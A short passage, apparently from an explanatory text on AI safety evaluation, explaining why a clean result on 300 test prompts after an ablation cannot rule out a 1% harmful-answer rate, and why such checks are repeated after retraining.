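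The sample size limits what the check can establish. If the model gives no harmful answers to 300 new prompts after the ablation, its true rate on prompts of that kind could still be 1%, since a model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that an intervention that works on one model may not work on another or in another setting. Developers should therefore repeat the check whenever they retrain the model or put it to a new use.
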